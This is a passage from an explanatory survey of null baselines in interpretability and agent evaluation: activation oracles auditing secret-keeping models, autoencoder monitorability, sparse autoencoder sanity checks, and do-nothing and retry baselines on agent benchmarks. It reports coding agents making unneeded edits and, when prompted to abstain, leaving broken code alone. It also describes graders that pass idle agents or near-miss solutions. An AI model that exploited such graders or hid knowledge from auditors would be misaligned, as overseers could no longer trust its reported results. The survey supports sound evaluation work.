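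Bersia and Gaintseva also found that training can make an oracle worse at naming a secret. They trained oracles on activations from the secret-keeping models, expecting the oracles to specialize. For one set of hint-giving targets, the original oracle recovered 94% of the words. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret recovered 71%, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret recovered only 35%. Linear probes could still detect the word inside the oracle. An oracle's failure to name a secret is therefore weak evidence that the target has none.

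### Predicting what a model will do

Explaining a model's ordinary behaviour may be harder than finding a planted secret. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of ordinary behaviour. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in models' replies, mostly to real users, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the output range of a function in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

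The evaluation asks a second language model, the predictor, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The null predictor reads only the transcript. The others can also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (a verbalizer described below) or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features. The table shows the probability that a predictor ranks an edit that mattered above one that did not, measured on 1,294 edits:

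| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Neither varying the number of tool calls nor having another model optimise the prompts overnight changed the result for Opus.

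The tools did affect Opus's predictions. With the language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had none, because the descriptions made Opus more likely to predict no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they described one as causing the other in only 3 of 479 cases.

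Karvonen and colleagues explain why the same kinds of tool can find a word that a model was trained to keep secret. The training leaves a concept in the model's activations that is not in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually some feature of the prompt. Anyone can read the prompt, but it is hard to tell which feature matters.

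The result is limited because the tools had read-only access and because nobody knows how well a perfect reader of activations could do on this task. Some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) argues that methods based on activations can still complement a model's written reasoning by locating the internal representations through which an intervention changes the output.

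### Explanations from the wrong conversation

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together. One turns an activation into a short English explanation, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation. Good reconstruction shows that the explanation carries information, but a reader may still not be able to tell what is true from reading it.

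*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this with line-ups. Each line-up contains one true statement about a conversation and up to eight false versions of it, with one or two details changed. A reader receives some evidence, such as the explanation, and ranks the statements. The score is the share of false versions ranked below the true one, so random ranking averages 0.5.

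But a reader may spot the true statement without evidence, for instance because the false versions resemble one another. Denamganaï therefore reruns each reader on the same line-up of statements with evidence from a different conversation. The score on this shuffled-input null is the "shuffled-evidence floor". The gain is the normalised score, with that floor as the null and a perfect ranking as the reference.

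These are some of the results for the model Qwen2.5-7B, on 96 conversations:

| Reader and evidence | Score | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, transcript | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Language model, explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Another autoencoder's reconstructor, explanation | 0.445 | 0.323 | 18.1% |
| The same reconstructor, true statement reworded | 0.721 | 0.699 | 7.3% |

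The last two rows show why the floor matters. The explanation helped in the row with a score of 0.445, even though that score looks worse than guessing. In the row with 0.721, which looks much better, the reader did nearly as well with an explanation of the wrong conversation, and the difference is not statistically significant.

The explanations helped readers tell which conversation a statement came from, with gains of 58% or more for most readers. But readers could rarely tell a true statement from a close but false one. On another model, Gemma-3-12B, the language model gained about 26% from explanations and 19% from an activation oracle's descriptions, though the oracle was only asked to "Describe this text" and never given a specific question.

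The transcript scores nearly perfectly partly because Denamganaï kept only false statements that a language model reading the transcript had rejected. A more fundamental problem is that the transcript is enough to answer every question, so the line-ups measure how much of the text the explanation preserves and cannot show whether it contains privileged information.

In a second experiment, Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that each came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and readers had to decide whether the hint had caused its answer. Denamganaï determined whether it had by asking Qwen the same question without the hint.

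Hints that changed the answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the comparison hints pointed to Qwen's own choice, which was usually right. A reader who knew the subject could therefore score 0.82 on one of the two question sets without knowing anything about Qwen. The floor does not account for this shortcut, because swapping the evidence also removes the question. To correct for it, Denamganaï added a second score that used only the cases where the hint was wrong.

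The explanations did not help the language model on those cases, and none of the 465 explanations mentioned a hint. Yet a linear probe on the same activations separated the two kinds of case with a score of about 0.73 on the full set of questions, where 0.5 is chance. The probe serves as a positive control, which the test with invented people lacked, and shows that the activations contained information that the explanations left out.

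Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, take a more favourable view of how much the explanations convey. They compared each explanation with one from a closely related text with a different answer. If the text says Alice lent Bob a book, the related text might say Bob lent it to Alice. After a few hundred training steps, a reader typically assigned the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as much probability with the right explanation as with the wrong one.

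This comparison is less neutral than Denamganaï's floor. An explanation of an unrelated conversation gives the reader nothing useful, but one that points to the opposite answer misleads them, so part of the ratio can come from the harm done by the wrong explanation.

Lek and colleagues also checked the claims in explanations from four released autoencoders against the source text. The text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the claims. Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model's internal state, since privileged information is by definition absent from the text. That defence does not apply to claims that the text contradicts, such as an invented name for a person whose real name appears in the text.

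### Describing how two models differ

Model diffing tools compare the behaviour of two models, such as an old and a new version of a chatbot. One such tool, from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), feeds both models' replies to a third language model. A sparse autoencoder breaks down the third model's activations into features. The tool then takes the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of replies and turns them into statements such as "Model A uses more tables".

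*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a method that uses no sparse autoencoder. A language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. Both methods worked from replies to 1,000 real user prompts. A language-model judge then tested their statements on 500 new prompts, recording how often a statement applied (its frequency) and how often it pointed to the right model when it did apply (its accuracy).

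Earlier work had used a single score, which in these terms is

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A statement that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Kempf and colleagues therefore report separately how often a statement applies and how often it is right when it does.

In three pairs of models, the simple method and the sparse autoencoder method had similar frequency and accuracy, and language models rated their statements about equally interesting. The simple method described behaviour at a more general level. For two versions of Gemini, for example, it reported that one used tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder method reported more "|" and "-" characters. Only the simple method detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave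 much shorter replies, with an average of 68 tokens compared with 496. However, it did not explicitly report that the newer Gemini used more mathematical notation, which the sparse autoencoder method did.

The tie suggests that this task does not require a sparse autoencoder. It is not evidence about whether a model's own activations are informative, because neither method looked at the activations of the models it compared. In one pair, both methods missed that researchers had trained a model to assume its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that this assumption never appeared in the replies, and they think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found it.

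## Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A sparse autoencoder breaks a language model's activations into simpler pieces, each of which ideally has a meaning people can recognise. The last comparison in the previous section was between a sparse autoencoder and a method without one. Researchers have also built nulls that keep the autoencoder but replace learned numbers with random ones, either in the language model or in the autoencoder. Several of these nulls scored almost as well as the fully trained versions. What this shows depends on which numbers were random and whether they affected the score.

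### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, represents each token at each layer as an activation of 2,304 numbers. Individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents far more than 2,304 concepts by giving each one a direction, which is a pattern across all the numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

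encoder: z = f(Ex + b)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. E, D, b and c hold learned values. The list z is much longer than x, but the function f sets nearly all its entries to zero. Researchers call each entry a latent. Every latent has its own direction, a column of D, so x̂ is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary (plus the constant c). In the standard design, training minimises

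‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the latents, and it pushes most of them to zero. Newer designs control the number of active latents more directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest for each token. None of these objectives measures whether the directions are meaningful, so researchers have to check that afterwards.

### Four ways to score an autoencoder

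Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so the scores are indirect. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, assembled a widely used set of tests that covers four kinds of score:

- **Reconstruction** is often reported as explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. It is a normalised score with the average as the null and perfect reconstruction as the reference.
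- **Automated interpretability** uses two language-model judges. One reads texts that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. The other uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it, and the score is its accuracy.
- **Sparse probing** starts from a concept, such as whether a text is in French. Researchers find the latent, or the few latents, whose values differ most between texts with and without the concept, and train a simple classifier on them.
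- **Causal editing** changes one fact in the model's output and tries to leave related facts alone. Researchers might replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score is the average of two rates: how often the intended change happens and how often the other facts stay the same.

### Autoencoders for an untrained model

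In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version was the model before any training. For two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token.

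They also included a control that ought to fail, in which they replaced every embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word never produced the same input twice.

On the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. On the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low.

A random network can score well because it still carries information about which word it received. An autoencoder can find a direction for that word, and a judge can describe the direction correctly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Latents in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while in the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. The interpretability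 score doesn't measure this difference, because an accurate description scores well whether or not the model had to learn what it describes.

SAEBench contains a similar comparison with a different outcome. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia-1B and on an untrained version of it. The autoencoders for the trained model did significantly better on most metrics, especially sparse probing and spurious correlation removal. The second of these measures how much of a classifier's learned reliance on gender to predict someone's profession disappears when the latents most associated with gender are deleted. The autoencoders for the untrained model did about as well as raw activations at probing, or worse. The trained model's autoencoders were only slightly more interpretable, which agrees better with Heap and colleagues' result.

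The random model scored better on one metric, targeted probe perturbation. This test deletes the latents most relevant to one class, such as dentists, and compares how much accuracy the classifier for that class loses with how much the other classifiers lose. Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding that the metric is bad. The metric measures changes within one model, and the random model's classifiers start from a much lower accuracy, so comparing the two models can be misleading.

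Chanin (2026) later found another problem with the metric in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Its scores fell as autoencoders received more training, at least when the test deleted 50 or more latents. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, advises researchers to avoid both this metric and spurious correlation removal. Sparse probing is therefore the best remaining evidence that autoencoders extract more from a trained model than from a random one.

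### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and put the randomness in the autoencoder. They built three nulls:

- In the **frozen decoder**, the latents' directions are random and never change. Only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the directions start out random and may move during training, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This allows a turn of up to 37 degrees.
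- In the **frozen encoder**, the weights that determine which texts activate each latent are random. The decoder and the activation thresholds still learn.

The main experiments used autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time. These are the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest latents across a batch of tokens:

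| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the nulls match fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single null achieved all three scores. The interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, which was 6 points behind on probing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which was 17 points behind on editing. The frozen encoder did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

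Picking the best null for each metric is a reasonable way to test whether an autoencoder can score well on that metric without fully learned parts. But it does not show that any one partly random autoencoder is as good as a trained one.

"Match" also overstates some of these results. The team ran significance tests on 30 comparisons per metric, covering two autoencoder designs, three layers across two language models and five frozen variants. The fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. The difference was not significant in the other 19 probing and editing comparisons, but with three training runs per variant, the tests could easily miss a real difference.

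### Which part each score depends on

The closest thing to a reply came in May 2026, in Chanin's audit of SAEBench. Chanin took a published autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma and made two damaged copies. In one, Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions between latents, so each latent activated on the same texts as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold that kept the usual number of latents active.

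| Test | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, standard set | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random autoencoder did worse than the trained one on all six tests, although the last row is weak evidence because the trained autoencoder's score varied by 0.029 between runs.

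Shuffling the decoder made no difference to probing or interpretability, because those tests use only the encoder's output. This helps explain the results with frozen parts, since two of Korznikov and colleagues' three nulls randomise the decoder but still train the encoder. The scores of 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing therefore come from an encoder trained on 500 million tokens of text. Surprisingly, an encoder can learn meaningful latents even when the decoder's directions are random or nearly so, but this does not mean that random latents look meaningful. The closer null for these two scores is the frozen encoder, which did worse than the fully trained autoencoder on both.

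### The lowest score worth beating

The gaps between trained and frozen autoencoders also look small because even a fully random autoencoder scores high. In the probing test, it got 0.744 with five latents, while random guessing gets 0.50. Researchers use the correct labels to choose those latents, and among thousands of candidates some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

An even simpler null is to probe the model's raw activations without an autoencoder. SAEBench reports 0.65 for this on layer 12 of Gemma. With that as the null and the fully trained autoencoder as the reference, the frozen decoder's normalised score for one latent is

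(0.692 − 0.65) / (0.721 − 0.65) ≈ 59%

The soft-frozen decoder gets about 13%, and the frozen encoder falls slightly below zero. These percentages are rough because the 0.65 comes from a separate experiment and the denominator is small. But they show a much larger gap than the raw scores, which are nearly tied.

SAEBench's interpretability test has a high baseline score for another reason. The judge sees 14 texts per latent, of which 10 are random and 4 are chosen because they activate it. A judge that always predicted "no activation" would be right 71% of the time if none of the random texts happened to activate the latent. The fully random autoencoder's score of 0.694 is no better than that. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so the soft-frozen decoder's 0.87 is well above the 50% that a constant answer would get.

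For causal editing, the obvious null baseline is an edit that changes nothing. It never makes the intended change and always preserves the other facts, so it scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder scores 0.720, a gain of 0.220 over this baseline. The frozen decoder, at 0.554, achieves about a quarter of that gain. The frozen encoder achieves 64% of it, and the soft-frozen decoder slightly exceeds it.

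On the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the editing metric could hardly have separated good autoencoders from bad ones, so the near ties there provide no information about the autoencoders. Fully trained autoencoders scored about 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. One frozen decoder for the Llama layer failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing accuracy at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. By those layers the model may already have copied the facts about Paris to later tokens, where the edit can't reach them.

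### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest null in the study, and the one whose name is most misleading. A turn of 37 degrees sounds modest. But suppose a latent starts in a random direction d₀, and t is the direction of some true feature at right angles to it. If both have length 1, training can turn the latent's direction to

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 t

This has a cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction, as the rule requires, and a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so nearly every feature is almost at right angles to nearly every starting direction. A soft-frozen latent can therefore start almost at right angles to a feature and end up with a cosine of 0.6 with it.

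Korznikov and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a similar calculation. They show that the probability of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the null cannot align with features beyond chance. The calculation rules out an exact match, but not a cosine of 0.6, which the null can reach for practically every feature.

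They also varied the limit, which makes it possible to see what the turning contributes. The bottom row is a frozen decoder with directions drawn in the same way as the others:

| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
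| 0° (frozen) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress that the probing and editing scores fall only slightly as the limit tightens from 37 to 18 degrees. But when the directions cannot turn at all, the editing score drops most of the way to 0.5, so most of the soft-frozen decoder's editing performance depends on the small turns it learns. The probing score shows no similar drop, as expected, because it doesn't use the decoder.

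Small changes of direction matter in ordinary training too. In one fully trained autoencoder, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they started. From this, Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that autoencoders lower their error by slightly adjusting random directions, without discovering new ones. The soft-frozen decoder is a good test of whether large changes of direction are necessary, and they seem not to be for editing on this layer, but it is a poor test of whether learning is necessary.

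For the frozen decoder in the main results, Korznikov and colleagues drew random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's real activations, so the directions already tended to align with patterns common in the model. Matching the covariance raised explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 but made little difference to probing or editing.

### Artificial data with known features

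Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations to check directly whether autoencoders find true features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. They gave four autoencoder designs the ideal settings, with exactly 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

In the simpler version of the test, all the features were equally common. TopK found 99.9% of them. This result is a positive control because it shows that the data contain enough information to find the features. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

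In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three each recovered 7–9%, almost all of which were among the most common.

An autoencoder can explain much of the variance in this test while recovering few features, because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. The rarest features appear about three times in a million activations, so missing them barely reduces the variance explained. The results of the simpler version are harder to explain, because all features in it are equally important and three designs still reconstructed the data fairly well with the wrong directions.

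TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained version. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on another team's data, in which the features were related more realistically, and TopK again recovered the features best.

### The metrics, the tool or both

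The evidence is strongest against how researchers have used the metrics. A high interpretability score does not show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, since autoencoders for random models get similar scores. Good reconstruction also does not show that the autoencoder's directions are the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

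A metric that is poor proof of success can still be useful for ranking autoencoders. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and compared their scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. For concepts that the autoencoders could be expected to represent, sparse probing scores had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with this match. Targeted probe perturbation scores had no correlation with it at the metric's standard setting. Spurious correlation removal failed a positive control at its standard setting, ranking a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The same kind of control also revealed poorly calibrated metrics for gene perturbation.

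The case against the tool rests on evidence that doesn't depend on whether a random autoencoder can get a good score. Results on artificial data count against three of the four designs, at least when features are independent. Chanin also cites studies in which strong simple baselines did better than autoencoders at practical tasks. Ordinary classifiers beat probes built on latents, and prompting was a better way to steer a model's behaviour. In the previous section, a sparse autoencoder also failed to help language models predict the effects of edits to a prompt.

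The four usual scores don't measure whether a latent that is active on a text stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, an older language model. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered a rare latent's chance of staying active from 64.5% to 49.7%. Common latents were much more stable. This test needs its own null, because a latent that is active on almost any text will stay active after rewording whatever it represents. Running the test on an autoencoder with a frozen encoder would show how stable latents are when the encoder hasn't learned what to respond to.

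## AI agents compared with doing nothing and with plain retries

The nulls in the previous section replaced learned numbers with random ones. The nulls for an AI agent either stop it from acting at all or keep the language model unchanged and remove its scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around it). They test whether an agent that does nothing would also pass, and whether the bare model would pass with the same budget. In 2025, researchers reported that doing nothing passed 38% of the tasks in one part of a popular benchmark, and that simple retries were about as accurate as the best of three published coding agents.

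### How doing nothing passed 38% of the tasks

The benchmark, τ-bench, comes from the company Sierra and tests customer-service agents. An agent receives a customer-service policy and tools for reading and changing a database, then talks to a customer simulated by a language model. Afterwards, a program compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. On some tasks, the program also checks that the agent's messages contain certain text.

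Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A correct agent looks up the booking and declines, which leaves the database unchanged. If the task requires no particular text, an agent that stops immediately also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested such an agent, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

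The do-nothing agent compares even better on τ-bench's measure of reliability, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all *k* attempts. An ordinary agent's score tends to fall as *k* rises, because the agent sometimes fails a task it solved before. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38% for any *k*.

A second null baseline, which prints everything in the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The text check requires only that a given string appear somewhere in the agent's messages, and on one kind of task that string is as short as "4".

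Language-model judges can make a similar mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". Constant replies have topped leaderboards scored by language models only when someone crafted them to do so, while plain ones scored below 1%.

### Reading a score with the null in mind

Princeton University's leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* lists 26 combinations of a model and a scaffold, all with models from 2025. The best score is 56%, and 13 of the 26 are below 38%. With doing nothing as the null and a perfect score as the reference, the best normalised score is

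(56 − 38) / (100 − 38) ≈ 29%

An agent with 44% gets about 10%, and the lowest entry, with 10%, gets −45%.

But an agent that scores 36% is not necessarily less useful than one that does nothing. The do-nothing agent resembles the rule of never forecasting a tornado, which was more accurate than Finley's forecasts. It fails every task that requires a database change, so it helps no customer with a legitimate request. An agent that scores 36% may have rebooked many flights correctly but also granted refunds it should have refused. Scoring requests that call for a change separately from those that don't would distinguish these agents.

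### Repairs to the benchmark

τ-bench has gone through several revisions. *τ²-Bench* (2025) introduced separate categories of check, including whether the agent took required actions and whether it conveyed required information. Either could catch an agent that does nothing, for instance by requiring it to look up the booking before refusing. In 2026 came Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, with corrections to the older tasks that the company says "tighten evaluation criteria". *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counted substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks between the two versions.

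Much of this work dealt with the opposite fault, tasks that a good agent could not pass. *SABER* (2025) came with a corrected version of τ-bench because wrong answer keys and vague tasks were holding scores down. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Its listed reasons for exclusion include answer keys that contradict the policy and tasks set on dates that have already passed. Developers have more reason to complain when a good agent fails than when an idle one passes.

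A November 2026 audit suggests that the flaw is still there. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a do-nothing agent on the airline and banking tasks of τ²-bench. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged and the grader does not score the agent's actions. On 23 of those, the grader requires no text either, so doing nothing gets full marks. If the airline domain still has 50 tasks, the do-nothing agent passes 46% of them, more than in 2025. The audit probably covered the corrected tasks, because Sierra released the banking tasks together with the corrections.

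The new kinds of check therefore exist, but they do not count towards the scores on these tasks. Requiring an action could penalise an agent that reached the right decision another way, and requiring a phrase could penalise one that refused in different words. A language-model judge would be more flexible but would itself need testing. Whatever the developers choose, they can at least publish the null baseline's score beside the others, as Zhu and colleagues ask in their checklist for benchmarks.

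A grader that fails the do-nothing agent can still accept flawed solutions, so nearly correct solutions are a stricter test. Zhang and colleagues also took correct solutions and removed one step or slightly changed one detail. On 33 of the 146 airline and banking tasks, the grader rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one of these near misses, and on average it rejected only 53% of them. On 36 of 106 tasks, the programming benchmark DeepSWE gave full marks to a correct patch with one block of changes missing.

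### When leaving things alone is the right answer

Deleting the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes would also remove the only test of whether agents hold back when they should, and many agents do not.

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, FixedBench, from 200 real bug reports. They had already applied the correct fix in each case, so the agent should leave the program unchanged. They ignored edits to comments, documentation and tests, and counted any other change as a failure. Five recent models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the fix appeared as the latest change in the project's history.

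Agents often did not check whether the bug still occurred, and some edited the code even after noticing that it did not. The prompt's wording made a large difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the fixed code alone in 60.5% of cases when given only the bug report, but in 36.5% when also told to edit the code. Telling it to reproduce the bug first did not help (47.5%). Telling it to reproduce the bug and then either fix it or abstain raised the figure to 88.5%. More reasoning effort had no significant effect. Gloaguen and colleagues think the unneeded edits come from training on tasks that nearly always require a change, though they did not test this.

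An empty patch scores 100% on FixedBench, so every agent loses to the null. The result says little about which is better overall, because the benchmark contains only cases where inaction is right. The team also gave the models ordinary bugs, where an empty patch scores 0%. The last column of the table averages the two scores, as if half of all bug reports were out of date:

| Agent | Leaves fixed code alone | Fixes real bugs | Average |
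|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, told to fix or abstain | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 60.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, told to fix or abstain | 88.5% | 65.5% | 77.0% |

All four agents beat the null on this mixture, but the better instructions have a drawback that appears in a third kind of case. For 150 issues, the team applied an incorrect fix by a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 71% of these cases with only the bug report, and in 81% with the option to abstain. For GPT-5.4 mini the figures were 77% and 94%. The two models resolved only 3% to 9% of these issues, close to the null's zero, compared with about a quarter of the same issues when no one had tried to fix them first. An agent that abstains more often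 therefore isn't necessarily better at judging when to abstain.

### What retries alone can achieve

The second null baseline keeps the model and removes the agent's scaffold. A fair comparison must give the bare model the same budget as the agent, because an agent may call its model dozens of times on one task. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so each call is another chance at a correct answer.

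Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a perfect checker recognises a correct answer. The probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A scaffold that makes five calls per task to plan, criticise and debug has to beat 83% to show that those steps help. Plain retries also use fewer calls, averaging (1 − 0.7⁵) / 0.3, or about 2.8 per task, because they stop at the first success.

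Both assumptions matter. All the cases in this table start from a 30% success rate on the first try:

| Situation | Success after five tries |
|---|---|
| Independent tries, perfect checker | 83% |
| Half the tasks at 60% per try, half impossible; perfect checker | 49% |
| 30% of tasks always solved, the rest never; perfect checker | 30% |
| Independent tries, checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | 73% |
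| Independent tries, no checker, one answer picked at random | 30% |

In the fourth row, each try has a 30% chance of producing a correct answer, a 7% chance of producing a wrong one that the checker accepts, and a 63% chance of rejection. The checker accepts an answer within five tries 90% of the time (1 − 0.63⁵). Only 30/37 of accepted answers are correct, so more tries could never raise the result above 81%.

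The checker must also be available to the agent. A coding agent can usually run the example tests in the problem description, so the retries may run them too. If the retries also used the hidden tests that determine the final score, they would have information that the agent lacks, and the comparison would be unfair.

### Three coding agents against three simple strategies

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made this comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They re-ran three published agents. When a program fails the example tests, LDB debugs it, Reflexion has the model reflect on what went wrong before trying again, and LATS explores alternative ways of writing it. Against these they set three strategies that involve no planning or reflection:

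- **Retry** calls the same model up to five times, until a program passes the example tests.
- **Warming** does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming's accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than the GPT-3.5 version of LDB and cost less than half as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that compared its agent with any of these three strategies on HumanEval.

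The costs are in dollars, which suits this comparison because calls differ in length and models differ in price. Nearly all the money went to GPT-4, so the cost ratios should hold even if its price changes. Escalation needs more care as a null baseline because it uses several models. If it beats an agent built on one of them, the choice of models may be part of the reason.

The tie means that debugging and reflection were not needed for these scores, but Kapoor and colleagues say that such techniques may help on harder programming tasks. They also point to OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason at length during training and outperformed GPT-4o with retries, even after accounting for computing costs. The models in their experiment are now several generations old, but the method still applies because a better model strengthens both the agent and its null baseline.

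### Evolving programs and keeping the best

Program evolution needs the same kind of null baseline. In this technique, a language model rewrites the best programs found so far, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses this technique, found scheduling rules that Google now uses in production.

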